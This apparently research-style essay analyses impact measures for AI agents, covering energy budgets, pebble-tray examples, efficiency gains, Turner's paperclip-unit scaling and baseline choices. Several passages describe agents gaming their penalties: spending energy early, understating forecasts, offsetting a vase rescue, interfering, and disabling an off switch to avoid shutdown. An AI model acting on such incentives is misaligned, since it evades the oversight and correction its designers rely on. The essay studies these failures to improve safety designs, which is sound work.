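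Between those extremes, energy use can be a badly wrong measure of physical change. Suppose an agent controls a sluice gate that weighs 10 tonnes. Raising it by 3 metres takes about 0.08 kilowatt-hours, ignoring friction, and diverts a river, which dries out one valley and floods another. Now suppose a 100-kilowatt furnace heats an empty hall for ten hours, using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. By the next day the heat has leaked away and the hall is as it was. Measured by energy use, the furnace still ranks about twelve thousand times higher than the gate.

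Including the river's own energy doesn't help much. If 100 cubic metres of water per second fall 10 metres, they release about 235,000 kilowatt-hours a day in either valley, provided the drop is the same. Compared with doing nothing, diverting the river changes only where the energy is released. To penalize the agent for that change, the designer would have to record where the energy would otherwise have gone, which means going back to comparing two descriptions of the world.

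Moving the stars would take an enormous amount of energy, so this measure would also give a huge score to a change that affects nobody.

Armstrong and Levinstein had a separate reason for leaving the AI's own electricity consumption off their list of variables. An AI uses electricity only when it is switched on, so this variable would differ even if the AI behaved harmlessly. They would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share was likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. A meter that coarse could detect an AI drawing power for a factory, but it would miss the sluice gate.

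### Stocks and flows

In the same comment as the pebble machine, Pattern asks about redirecting a river with dams or new channels. This example shows why the gate is so hard to measure. The energy budget E is a stock, an amount that the agent holds and can use up, whereas a river is a flow that an agent can direct without holding any of it. A dam stores energy in its reservoir and also lets the agent control when and where the water runs. A new channel stores nothing but still changes who gets the water.

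The pebble trays can illustrate the same difference. Two neighbours, Ann and Ben, each have a tray of five pebbles and a machine that uses 10 units of energy to convert each pebble. A supply of 30 units normally goes to Ann, who always converts the same three pebbles. One agent owns a separate tray, a machine and a battery holding 30 units. Another agent has one unit, just enough to work a switch that sends Ann's supply to Ben, who would also convert three pebbles.

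| | Agent with the battery | Agent with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Energy held | 30 | 1 |
| Most energy it can spend | 30 | 1 |
| Most pebbles that end up different | 3 | 6 |
| Outcomes it can choose between | 26 | 2 |

If the second agent flips the switch, Ann's three pebbles stay plain and three of Ben's turn to obsidian, so six pebbles differ from the baseline. Measured by physical change, the second agent is twice as powerful as the first. Measured by energy, it is a thirtieth as powerful, and it is also much less powerful by the count of outcomes, because it can't choose which pebbles change. Ann would probably still worry more about the switch.

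If the supply arrived every day, ten units would let the agent direct 300 units over ten days. A designer could add to the measure by listing every switch, valve and gate the agent can operate, along with the energy that passes through each. The list would include the sluice gate, but it would give the same number whether the 235,000 kilowatt-hours a day ran down an empty valley or turned the turbines that supply a hospital.

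## What efficiency gains do to each measure

The agent with the five-pebble tray has 30 units of energy and spends 10 on something unrelated to pebbles. An energy measure falls by 10 whatever machine the agent owns. The other measures depend on how much energy the machine needs, so the table shows the same loss for three versions of the machine.

| Cost per use | Energy | Uses | Reachable arrangements |
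|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 → 20 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 16 |
| 6 | 30 → 20 | 5 → 3 | 32 → 26 |
| 2 | 30 → 20 | 15 → 10 | 32 → 32 |

As the machine improves, the number of uses lost rises from one to two to five, because a better machine can run more times on the same 10 units. Meanwhile, the number of arrangements lost falls from 10 to 6 to zero. Five uses are enough to make any arrangement of five pebbles, so with the best machine, an agent with ten uses can reach as many arrangements as an agent with fifteen.

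The loss of arrangements can grow or shrink as the machine becomes more efficient, so knowing only that it has improved isn't enough to predict the direction. On a tray of twenty pebbles, losing 10 units of energy removes 2.68 bits when each conversion takes 10 units, 4.01 bits when it takes 6 and 0.76 bits when it takes 2. At first, only the shortage of energy limits the agent, so more efficient conversions make each unit matter more. Once the agent can convert most of the tray, it starts to run out of pebbles instead, and each unit matters less.

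Relative reachability, which averages the loss over all 32 arrangements of the small tray, behaves like the last column of the table. It scores the wasted 10 units at 0.31, then 0.19, then 0 as conversion takes less energy. Its score for converting one pebble rises only from 0.47 to 0.50, because conversion is permanent however little energy it takes. That seems fair as long as only pebbles matter. If the wasted energy could have heated a house, the measure would not count that loss unless someone had included the house in the list of states.

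A measure of physical change scores three converted pebbles as 3, whichever machine converts them. If energy use is the proxy for that change, the same three pebbles score 30, 18 or 6, depending on whether the machine uses 10, 6 or 2 units of energy per pebble. A penalty on energy use therefore falls to a fifth of its size per pebble when energy use per pebble drops from 10 units to 2, even though the designer hasn't changed the penalty rate.

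### More ability from the same energy

Reducing the energy per use from 10 units to 6 lets the agent convert the whole tray with its 30 units. It would have needed 50 with the old machine, so the improvement helps it as much as 20 extra units would have, but the energy measure stays at 30.

The measure can even fall when the agent becomes able to do more. Suppose the agent uses 10 units on experiments that let it convert each pebble with only 4 units. It has 20 units left, so the measure has fallen by a third, but the agent can now convert five pebbles, two more than before.

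An efficiency gain raises empowerment only if the agent has time to use it. With five steps to act, the improvement from 10 units to 6 raises empowerment from 4.70 bits to 5, but with three steps empowerment stays at 4.70.

These differences change what an agent does under a penalty. Suppose each converted pebble earns a reward of 1, and the designer subtracts half of any gain in power. Without gaining any power, the agent can convert three pebbles and score 3. It could convert all five by taking 20 units of fuel from a neighbour's shed, or by improving the machine so that each use takes 6 units instead of 10. If the designer measures power in units of energy, taking the fuel scores 5 − 10 = −5 and improving the machine scores 5 − 0 = 5. If the designer measures power in uses, each plan gains two uses and scores 5 − 1 = 4.

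Many people would prefer the energy measure's result, since an agent that modifies its own machine does less harm than one that steals from a shed. But the energy measure would also assign zero to improvements that nobody should ignore. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* distinguishes narrowly improving an algorithm for the task at hand from inventing a powerful algorithm that works for almost anything, which changes an agent's ability to achieve most goals far more.

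The same distinction applies to machines. Suppose an agent has a pebble machine, a loom and a drill that share a battery of 30 units, and each machine uses 10 units per run. If we count only how often each machine runs, the agent has 20 possible combinations. A better lens that halves the energy the pebble machine needs raises this to 30, and a better motor that halves the energy all three need raises it to 84. Both improvements leave the energy measure unchanged and raise the maximum number of pebble-machine runs from three to six. The measurer can distinguish them only by looking at what the agent could do with all its machines.

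Turner expected his method to penalise general self-improvement steeply, but this remains an informal prediction. He listed the lack of a formal treatment of self-improvement as one of the method's flaws.

### Repricing energy already spent

On Monday, the agent burns 10 units of energy that could have run the machine once instead. On Tuesday, an engineer reduces the energy the machine needs per use to 2 units. The same 10 units would now run the machine five times.

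If the designer leaves Monday's penalty at one use, a second agent that waits until Wednesday to burn its 10 units is penalized for five uses, even though both agents finish the week with the same machine and 20 units, enough for ten uses. An agent that hears about the coming improvement therefore has a reason to spend its energy early, while the penalty is low.

The designer could instead revise Monday's penalty to five uses. Both agents then receive the same penalty, but the revision comes too late to affect what the first one did on Monday. The agent would also do better if the engineer failed, because every improvement increases the penalty for all the energy the agent has ever burned.

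An efficiency gain also lets the agent do more with energy it has already saved. The 20 units in its battery were enough for two uses on Monday and are enough for ten on Tuesday. The agent has gained power without doing anything, because somebody else improved the efficiency. A penalty that covers only what the agent causes would rightly ignore this gain, but people who want to notice growing power would want to know about it.

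### Today's cost, a forecast or the physical minimum

To convert energy into a number of uses, a measurer has to choose a figure for the energy per use and divide by it. Suppose the machine needs 10 units per use today and has an even chance of needing only 2 by the time the agent runs it, so the expected amount is 6. Suppose also that no machine could ever do the job with less than 0.5 units.

| Cost the measurer uses | Units per use | Uses with 30 units | Uses lost with 10 units |
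|---|---|---|---|
| Today's cost | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected future cost | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Physical minimum | 0.5 | 60 | 20 |

Today's energy per use is the easiest figure to find, since anyone can run the machine once and read the meter. A measure based on it is right for an agent that is about to use all its energy. It is too low for an agent that stores energy or could design a better machine itself, and it doesn't reflect an improvement until it arrives. If the energy per use then falls to 2, the measure jumps at once from 3 uses to 15.

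An expected future cost takes account of likely improvements, but the measurer must also choose a date, because the cost may be very different next week and in twenty years. Using the average cost also understates how many uses the agent can expect. The agent will have either 3 uses or 15, which averages 9, not the 5 in the table. The loss likewise averages 3 uses instead of 2. Rare breakthroughs widen the gap. With a one in ten chance that the cost falls to 0.5, and otherwise no change, the average cost is 9.05, which allows 3 uses, while the average number of uses is 8.7. A measurer who worries about breakthroughs should therefore average the uses rather than the costs.

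An impact penalty needs two forecasts of the energy per use, one if the agent acts and one if it does nothing. If the agent's research would lower the energy per use to 6 and it would otherwise stay at 10, the difference is two uses, and the penalty should cover both. The agent probably knows more about its research than anyone else does, but if it supplies the forecasts, it can lower its penalty by understating its chance of success.

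The physical minimum requires no forecast, and no invention can change it. But because it is constant, dividing an energy budget by it only converts the energy into different units. With a minimum of 0.5 units per pebble, an agent with 30 units scores 60 both before and after its real machine improves from 10 units per pebble to 2. Like the energy meter, the measure doesn't register efficiency gains. It does give an upper limit, since the agent can never convert more than 60 pebbles, whatever it invents.

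### How close real processes come to the minimum

That ceiling is more useful for some processes than for others. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap. The ceiling is therefore a reasonable guide to what a smelter's owner could make from a given amount of energy.

Pattern's obsidian is a less clear-cut case. Obsidian is a natural glass made mostly of silica, and quartz is crystalline silica. Melting a kilogram of quartz takes about 2 megajoules of heat, but silica glass holds only about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram more free energy than quartz. A perfect machine would recover nearly all the heat as the glass cooled and use it to melt the next pebble, so it would need about a twentieth of the energy a simple furnace does, the ratio of 0.5 to 10 in the table.

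For some materials, the minimum energy requirement is below zero. Copper often comes from sulphide ore, and burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. A copper works could therefore in principle be a net source of energy, though in practice digging and crushing around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper takes a great deal of energy. Dividing an energy budget by a negative requirement gives a meaningless result, and a requirement of zero would allow an unlimited number of uses.

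A minimum energy per kilogram of material also misses the savings from doing the same job with less material. A drinks company that makes its cans half as heavy halves the energy used to make the metal for each can, even if the smelter is no more efficient. To find the minimum energy for delivering a drink, the measurer would have to consider every possible design, including those without a can.

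### When the temperature sets the price

Computing has a minimum that depends on the surroundings. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure, the memory might hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0 either way, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to absorb at least as much as the memory lost, and at temperature T that means absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

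Erasing one bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, that limit is 100 times higher. If two agents had identical batteries and computers that used the minimum energy per bit, the one at 3 K could erase 100 times as many bits as the one at 300 K.

A refrigerator doesn't get around this. Cooling the computer to 3 K in a warm room cuts the heat from each erasure to a hundredth, but pumping that heat back up to 300 K takes at least 99 times as much energy as the heat itself. The minimum total is exactly what the erasure would have needed at 300 K. The energy needed therefore depends on how cold a place the agent can send its waste heat to.

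Today's chips use many thousands of times Landauer's minimum for each bit they switch, so moving one to deep space would improve its efficiency by far less than a hundredfold. The minimum also applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything, and such a computer has no fixed minimum energy use if it runs slowly enough.

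### Saving energy for a colder universe

A joule can erase more bits at a lower temperature, so it should erase more in the future, because the universe is still cooling as it expands. In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) concluded that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources and then lie dormant until the distant future, when it could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with them. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and offered it as one explanation for why we see no sign of aliens.

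The sleeping civilisation is an extreme case of the agent that saved its battery until Tuesday. Its energy stays the same while it sleeps, but the computing it could do grows by a factor of 10³⁰. A measure based on today's efficiency treats it as an ordinary civilisation with a large store of fuel. A measure based on the future efficiency is absurd in another way, because using one joule today counts as losing computing that would now take 10³⁰ joules. A penalty on that loss would prevent almost any use of energy today, even switching on a lamp.

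Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument for aliens sleeping until the universe cools rests on a hidden assumption that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by passing it to the universe's background radiation. That may be true in the distant future, but the universe today contains vast systems that are far from their maximum entropy. A civilisation can move its disorder into those systems, using up one bit of their order for each bit it erases. This exchange rate doesn't depend on the background temperature, so waiting doesn't improve it.

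The reply looks right, partly because Bennett, Hanson and Riedel built a concrete model of the process, while the original argument was informal. It accepts Landauer's minimum and disputes only the claim that waiting reduces the energy needed for each erasure. It also suggests measuring a civilisation's capacity for erasing bits by the order it can use up instead of by its energy in joules. This wouldn't require forecasting the temperature, but no instrument measures that order, and we still wouldn't know how many pebbles the civilisation could turn into obsidian.

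### A paperclip as the unit of impact

Another way to set the scale is to compare every action with a small standard one. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent signals it. The agent calculates the penalty it would receive for sending the signal and uses it as the unit of impact. The penalty reflects how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty for using the device comes mainly from the small reduction in the agent's resources.

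The designer allows the agent N units in total, and each action uses up

scaled penalty = penalty / (N × unit).

The agent's task score is always between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no penalty. An action with a scaled penalty above 1 is therefore always worse than doing nothing, so the agent never chooses one.

Suppose an action has a penalty of 0.02 and the designer allows 10 units. If the paperclip device has a penalty of 0.01, the scaled penalty is 0.02 / (10 × 0.01) = 0.2, and the agent can take five such actions. If an engineer then replaces the device with one that needs a tenth of the energy, the device's penalty falls to 0.001. The scaled penalty for the same action rises to 0.02 / (10 × 0.001) = 2, so the agent can't take it even once, although the action and its effects haven't changed.

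A more efficient device therefore makes this agent more cautious, whereas it would let an agent under an energy budget do more. Too much caution is a better mistake than too little in a safety measure, but here it is permanent, because the agent recalculates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value it has ever found. If the efficient device breaks and the old one returns, the unit stays at 0.001. The agent would also keep an estimate that was too low by mistake.

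Turner chose this rule to keep the unit no larger than the impact of making a paperclip, so that N units would be a trustworthy upper limit. For the same reason, he suggested taking the smallest non-zero penalty among 50 similar actions, which lets the most efficient of 50 gadgets set the allowance. He also set a penalty of 1.01, enough to rule an action out, for anything the agent expects to increase the unit. This prevents the agent from loosening its own limit, but an engineer could still tighten it by accident.

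Turner expected the unit to vary along with the impacts it scales, and it does if everything improves together. If every machine becomes ten times as efficient, the action's penalty might fall from 0.02 to 0.002 while the unit falls from 0.01 to 0.001, leaving the scaled penalty at 0.2. The scaling fails when the device improves and the other machines don't.

If everything except the device improves instead, the agent can do more with the same allowance. Turner discusses a similar case, in which an agent has a solar system's worth of computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). He expects the agent's penalties and allowance to stay roughly the same, because it keeps recalculating the unit. But he adds that it might make several times as many paperclips, since it would have more efficient ways to use the allowance. The allowance would still limit how much the agent's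 abilities change, but not how many paperclips it makes.

If the device had no measurable effect, the unit would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. Turner's rule for that case gives every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01, so the agent stops. If it also reports that it has entered this mode, people can take it offline. As the device approaches perfect efficiency, the agent has less and less room to act, until it can't do anything.

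One commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* had a related worry that such an agent might not be able to do anything useful. People might understand and accept the paperclip device, while any other action made them slightly more likely to switch the agent off. A change in the chance of being switched off changes what the agent can achieve, so it adds to the penalty and might rule those other actions out. Turner thought most actions would change that chance at least slightly, and he deliberately left this effect out of the unit. He saw the effect partly as an advantage, because it would discourage actions that people might disapprove of.

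The commenter's worry is more serious when the device is efficient. Suppose every ordinary action carries a penalty of 0.0005 for this reason alone. If N is 10 and the unit is 0.01, the scaled penalty is 0.005, so the agent can take 200 such actions. With a unit of 0.001, it can take 20. With a unit of 0.00001, the scaled penalty is 5, and the agent can't take any.

The designer could make up for a smaller unit by raising N. Turner recommends starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the agent becomes useful, so that its impact doesn't surprise anyone. After the tenfold improvement in the device, raising N from 10 to 100 would restore the old allowance. But someone has to establish that the unit fell because of the new device and not because the agent's resources had grown. If the resources had grown, the agent's other penalties would probably have fallen too, and raising N would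 give the agent ten times its old allowance.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) keeps the penalty for a mild action as one option for the scale, but its experiments use a different one. They divide the penalty by the total the agent could achieve on a set of auxiliary goals (extra goals used only for measuring) after doing nothing for a step. The agent recalculates this total in each new situation and doesn't keep the smallest value, so one efficient gadget can't permanently tighten the limit. The ratio also has a fixed meaning. In the boards with a goal square, for example, reaching it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the total and the ratio was 1. When Turner and colleagues multiplied the ratio by more than 1, the agent stopped going to the goal.

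An efficiency gain can still have odd effects on this scale. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to convert as many pebbles as possible, and the agent burns 10 of its 30 units. At 10 units per use, it could have converted three pebbles and can now convert two, so the ratio is 1/3. At 6 units per use, it goes from five pebbles to three, and the ratio is 2/5. At 2 units per use, it can convert all five pebbles before and after, so the ratio is 0. If it burned another 10 units, the ratio would again be 0, because the remaining 10 are just enough for all five pebbles. If it then burned those, the ratio would be 1.

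## What random losses of energy do to each measure

Pattern's other doubt about the pebble machine was that random factors might change the amount of energy. We can test this with the original budget of 101 units, of which the agent spends 2. A random loss now removes a further 0 to 9 units. All ten amounts are equally likely, and nobody knows the amount when the agent spends its 2 units.

Without the random loss, the spending leaves the agent with one fewer use if each use takes 100 or 10 units, and two fewer if each use takes 1 unit. With the loss, it leaves the agent with an average of 0.2 fewer uses at 100 or 10 units per use, and 2 fewer at 1 unit per use.

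### How the noise removes the rounding

When each use of the machine takes 100 units, an agent that has spent nothing can still run it after a random loss of 0 or 1 units, but not after a larger loss. An agent that has spent 2 units has only 99 before any loss, so it can't run the machine at all. The spending therefore prevents the use in two cases out of ten. In the other eight, the random loss would have prevented it anyway.

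If each use takes 10 units, an agent that has spent nothing has ten uses left when the random loss is 0 or 1 units, and nine when it is larger. An agent that has spent 2 units ends up with between 90 and 99 units, which always gives nine uses. So the spending again changes the number of uses left in two cases out of ten. If each use takes 1 unit, spending 2 units always removes two uses.

The general rule depends on the remainder, the energy left over once the agent has run the machine as often as it can. Spending 2 units costs a use only if the remainder is 0 or 1. When each use takes 10 units and the loss is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, the remainder is also equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, so the chance is 2 in 10. The same reasoning works for any whole-number cost c and any spending s smaller than c. Larger spending consists of some full uses, which the agent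 certainly loses, plus a smaller part. So as long as the energy doesn't run out,

expected uses lost = s / c

exactly, whatever the starting budget.

Spending s units reduces the expected number of uses by s/c, whatever the starting budget, only if the range of random losses covers the energy needed for one use or a whole multiple of it. If each use takes 10 units and the world takes 0 to 14, the remainder is 0 or 1 in four cases out of fifteen, so spending 2 units reduces the expected number of uses by 0.27 instead of 0.2. If each use takes 100 units, a loss of 0 to 9 covers only a tenth of one use, so the starting budget still matters. Spending 2 units then reduces the expected number of uses by 0.2 from a budget of 101 and by zero from a budget of 150, while s/c is 0.02. A loss spread evenly over 0 to 99 units would give 0.02 from either budget.

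Noise also improves relative reachability on the five-pebble tray. When the agent has 30 units and each use takes 10, burning one unit scores 0.31 without noise, the same as burning ten. If a random 0 to 9 units are then lost, burning one unit makes a difference only when the loss is zero, so its average score falls to 0.03. Burning ten still scores 0.31, so the scores now have the same ten-to-one ratio as the energy burned.

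That is an improvement, but the noise only turns the count of uses into energy divided by the energy needed per use. The designer still has to find the right value for the energy needed per use, and that value can still fall.

### What the average hides

The average loss is 0.2 uses at both 100 and 10 units per use, but the possible losses are very different. At 100 units per use, the agent removes either the only use or nothing. At 10 units per use, it can at most reduce ten uses to nine.

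The next table gives three ways to score the same spending. Each entry shows the figure without the spending and then with it.

| Cost per use | Expected uses | Chance of at least one use | Uses after the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 → 0 | 20% → 0% | 0 → 0 |
| 10 | 9.2 → 9 | 100% → 100% | 9 → 9 |
| 1 | 96.5 → 94.5 | 100% → 100% | 92 → 90 |

The chance of at least one use is the right measure for a machine that somebody needs exactly once, such as a pump that must start during a flood. It ignores every use after the first, so an agent with 96 expected uses could waste most of them without changing that chance.

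In the first row, the worst-case figure doesn't reflect what the agent loses by spending. With 101 units, the largest random loss would leave the agent with no uses, so the figure is zero before the agent spends anything, and it stays at zero if spending removes the agent's remaining 20 per cent chance of a use. If the agent starts with 109 units instead, it has one guaranteed use. Spending 2 units reduces that to an 80 per cent chance, so the worst case falls from one use to none. The expected number of uses falls by 0.2 in both cases, so the average doesn't show whether the agent lost a guarantee or its last slim chance.

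A worst-case figure also requires a limit on how much energy can be lost. A leaky battery might have such a limit, but if a storm can destroy the whole supply, the worst case is zero for every plan.

An average also doesn't show how much risk an agent has taken. If an agent stakes its 30 units on a fair coin and ends up with 60 units or none, its expected energy hasn't changed. On the tray, though, it has exchanged three certain conversions for an even chance of five or none. A sensible compromise might be to penalise the fall in expected uses and separately forbid plans that reduce the chance of at least one use below a set minimum. If the agent has 101 units and each use takes 100, that chance is only 20 per cent before the agent does anything, so the rule would also have to specify who is responsible for the shortfall.

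The remaining measures also depend on when the agent learns about the loss. With 30 units on the tray, an agent that can read its battery before acting averages 4.07 bits of empowerment, down from 4.70. If it must choose its three actions before it knows the loss, it has 4.03 bits, because an attempt to convert a third pebble usually fails. By the measure of physical change, a plan to convert three pebbles now scores 2.1 instead of 3, so the faulty battery reduces the agent's penalty for the same attempt.

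### Who caused the loss

Someone watching only the meter sees just the total drop. A drop of 0 or 1 means the agent can't have spent 2 units, and a drop of 10 or 11 means it must have. Any drop from 2 to 9 is equally likely with or without the spending, so a single theft of 2 units can't be proved four times out of five. If the agent takes 2 units every day for ten days, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one day's drop will prove it.

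The agent can't wait that long to calculate an impact penalty, because it needs the figure while it is choosing a plan. It has to compare the plan with a baseline. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline describes what happens by default, which may not be what should happen. The baseline is meant to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause.

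A battery with a steady leak shows how well the three baselines that Naiff and Goel compare handle energy losses. The battery holds 30 units, and a wire drains one unit at every step for ten steps. At each step, the penalty is the absolute difference between the agent's energy and the baseline. The agent can cut the wire at step 1, before any energy drains. It can then undo this by reconnecting the wire at step 2 and burning the extra unit at step 3.

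| Baseline | Do nothing | Cut the wire | Cut it, then undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 55 | 0 | 53 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 55 | 2 |
| Inaction at each step, with a forecast | 0 | 10 | 20 |

With the starting state as the baseline, an agent that does nothing is 1 unit short after the first step, 2 after the second and so on, which adds up to 55 over ten steps. The agent is penalised for a leak it didn't cause, and it can avoid the whole penalty by cutting the wire. If the wire supplies a neighbour's heater, the agent has a reason to cut off the neighbour's heating, which researchers call interference.

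With the inaction baseline, the agent gets no penalty for the leak. But suppose the wire is faulty and people offer a one-off reward of 20 for cutting it. If the agent cuts the wire and leaves it cut, it drifts further from the baseline at every step and ends with 20 − 55 = −35. If it collects the reward and then undoes the repair to offset it, it ends with 18.

The stepwise inaction baseline restarts the comparison at each step. The last row of the table combines it with a forecast of the battery at step 10. Cutting the wire saves 10 units, so the agent is penalized 10 once and keeps a net reward of 10. Reconnecting the wire would count as a new impact, so the agent leaves it cut.

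### The same problems on small boards

In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent that took the sushi off the belt was also interfering, since moving the dish didn't get the agent to its goal any sooner. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8, where 1 is the best result. Adding a penalty for lost reachability, measured from the starting state, lowered the score to 0, so the penalty caused the interference. With either inaction baseline, every penalty they tried gave a score close to 1.

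Their vase board rewards the agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. With the inaction baseline, many versions of the penalty led the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. One version that avoided this counted only losses and ignored how long it takes to reach a state. Taking the vase off made no state unreachable, since the agent could always put it back, so there was no penalty to cancel. Counting only losses would also stop the offsetting in the battery example, though it ignores gains in power. With the stepwise baseline, no version led the agent to put the vase back.

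*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* changes one design choice in its penalty at a time and tests the results on five boards, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. When the penalty was measured from the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. With the inaction baseline, the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. With a stepwise baseline and a forecast, it avoided the side effects on all five boards.

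These results support the stepwise baseline for predictable changes but provide less evidence about random ones. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* had perfect models of their boards. Krakovna and colleagues' forecasting method assumes that nothing happens by chance, so they left out the stepwise results for their off-switch board, which broke that assumption.

Random losses make the comparison harder because the real loss and the loss in the imagined baseline may differ. If the designer draws the two separately from 0 to 9 units, an agent that does nothing will differ from its baseline by 3.3 units on average. Spending 2 units raises this only to 3.68, so most of the penalty is noise. In a simulator, the designer can replay the same random loss with and without the spending, which gives a penalty of 0 for doing nothing and 2 for spending 2 units. Outside a simulator, the designer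 can't replay the loss. Subtracting one average from the other gives the same penalties, but it also means that a fair gamble scores zero again.

### Being switched off, and holes in the battery

An agent that is switched off loses all its power because of somebody else's action. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner warns that measuring impact from the agent's current state would give it a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because it is running and could stay running, so letting people switch it off would count as an enormous change. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that in a range of situations most reward functions already favour avoiding deactivation, so such a penalty would make an existing problem worse.

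Experiments with starting-state baselines gave conflicting results on this. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent left the off switch alone under every such penalty, perhaps because disabling it is irreversible. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch unless the penalty strength, λ, was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for each test, while Turner and colleagues normally used 0.67, which may explain some of the difference.

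The stepwise baseline also fails on this board if the comparison covers only one step. An agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch at the next, so its survival counts as almost certain whether it acts now or waits. *Conservative Agency* gives an example with a single extra goal, staying switched on. At the discount used in the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. The remedy is to compare a forecast in which the agent keeps doing nothing with one in which it disables the switch and then does nothing.

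The length of the forecast also matters for a battery. If the agent makes a hole that leaks 30 units in total, one per step, a nine-step forecast of the energy level shows a loss of only 9. The measure doesn't count the other 21 against the agent, because by the time they leak, the hole is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences from the baseline over all future steps, giving later ones less weight.

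With a stepwise baseline, even a complete forecast doesn't encourage the agent to repair damage. Suppose a task requires opening a valve for one step, and one unit of energy escapes at every step until the agent closes it. With a forecast over ten steps, the penalty for opening the valve is 10. Closing it at step 2 adds a penalty of 9, because it saves nine units that would otherwise escape, so the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, the total penalty is 55 if the agent leaves the valve open and 10 if it closes it at step 2.

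Vika gives a more alarming version in which a car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and its default course then takes it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens. After that, braking counts as a deviation from a default in which the car hits the pedestrian. Braking is a kind of offsetting, so a baseline that removes every reason to offset also removes this reason to brake.

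Vika prefers to use the inaction baseline and change the reward so that it lasts as long as the task stays done. If the agent gets a reward of 8 for each step the faulty wire stays cut, leaving it cut for ten steps gives a net reward of 80 − 55 = 25, while undoing the repair gives 8 − 2 = 6. This seems right for the wire, but the designer has to know which effects belong to the task and set the reward high enough to offset them. The baseline also has to be forecast from the beginning, and random losses make the forecast less accurate over time. After a hundred steps, each with a loss of 0 to 9 units, the total loss typically differs from its average by about 29 units.

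### Losses the agent already expects

A designer might try to avoid baselines by penalising surprises, measured by how far the agent's own estimate of what it will be able to do rises or falls. The motivation is that people often feel something has affected them when it changes what they expect to be able to do.

An agent with accurate beliefs expects no such change on average. Its estimate today is the average of the estimates it might have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities:

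estimate today = sum over possible news of (probability of the news × estimate after it)

With 101 units of energy and 10 units per use, the agent expects 9.2 uses before it learns the size of the random loss. It then has a 20 per cent chance of finding that it has ten uses, a rise of 0.8, and an 80 per cent chance of finding nine, a fall of 0.2. The average change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

If the agent already plans to burn 2 units, its estimate is nine uses today and will still be nine tomorrow, so the measure misses the planned loss completely. If the penalty counts unexpected gains as well as losses, it even gives the agent a reason to burn the energy. Leaving the energy alone has an expected penalty of 0.32, while burning the 2 units has a penalty of zero because nine uses are then certain.

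The designer could instead estimate what the agent could do if it stopped following its plan and made the best use of its energy. This estimate falls when the agent burns its energy, but it can fail to rise when the agent gains some. An agent with 30 units and easy access to 20 more in a neighbour's shed can already convert all five pebbles by this measure. Taking the fuel therefore leaves its measured power unchanged, even though people only notice that power when the agent uses it.

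Each action has to be compared with inaction. Burning 2 units leaves 9 expected uses instead of the 9.2 that inaction would leave, so the loss is 0.2 however long the agent has planned it. Taking the fuel allows five conversions, while an agent that kept doing nothing would have energy for three. The comparison has to assume continued inaction, because an agent that waits only one step and then does its best takes the fuel anyway.

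*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps this structure, describing attainable utility preservation as a comparison with a baseline action that penalises changes in either direction. Its own method adjusts λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That rate is another average, so someone still has to decide whether losing a machine's only use is worse than losing one of ten uses.

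### Random gains

The arithmetic is the same when the world adds energy. If an agent has 99 units, each use takes 100 and the sun adds 0 to 9 units, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of one use. Spending 2 units first reduces that chance to 70 per cent, so the agent again loses 0.2 uses on average.

The baselines have the same effect with random gains as with losses. If the penalty counts gains relative to the starting state, a sunny day increases the penalty, which gives the agent a reason to cover its solar panel. With either inaction baseline, the comparison includes the same sunshine, so the sunshine adds no penalty.

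An agent can also gamble for a large energy gain while incurring only a small penalty. Suppose it uses 2 units of energy on a gamble with a one in a thousand chance of winning 10,000. The expected gain is 8 units, so a penalty on expected energy penalizes the agent for 8. If the agent wins, it can run a 10-unit machine a thousand more times, and from the next step a stepwise baseline includes the winnings in the energy the agent would have had anyway.

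## Correcting an energy measure for efficiency

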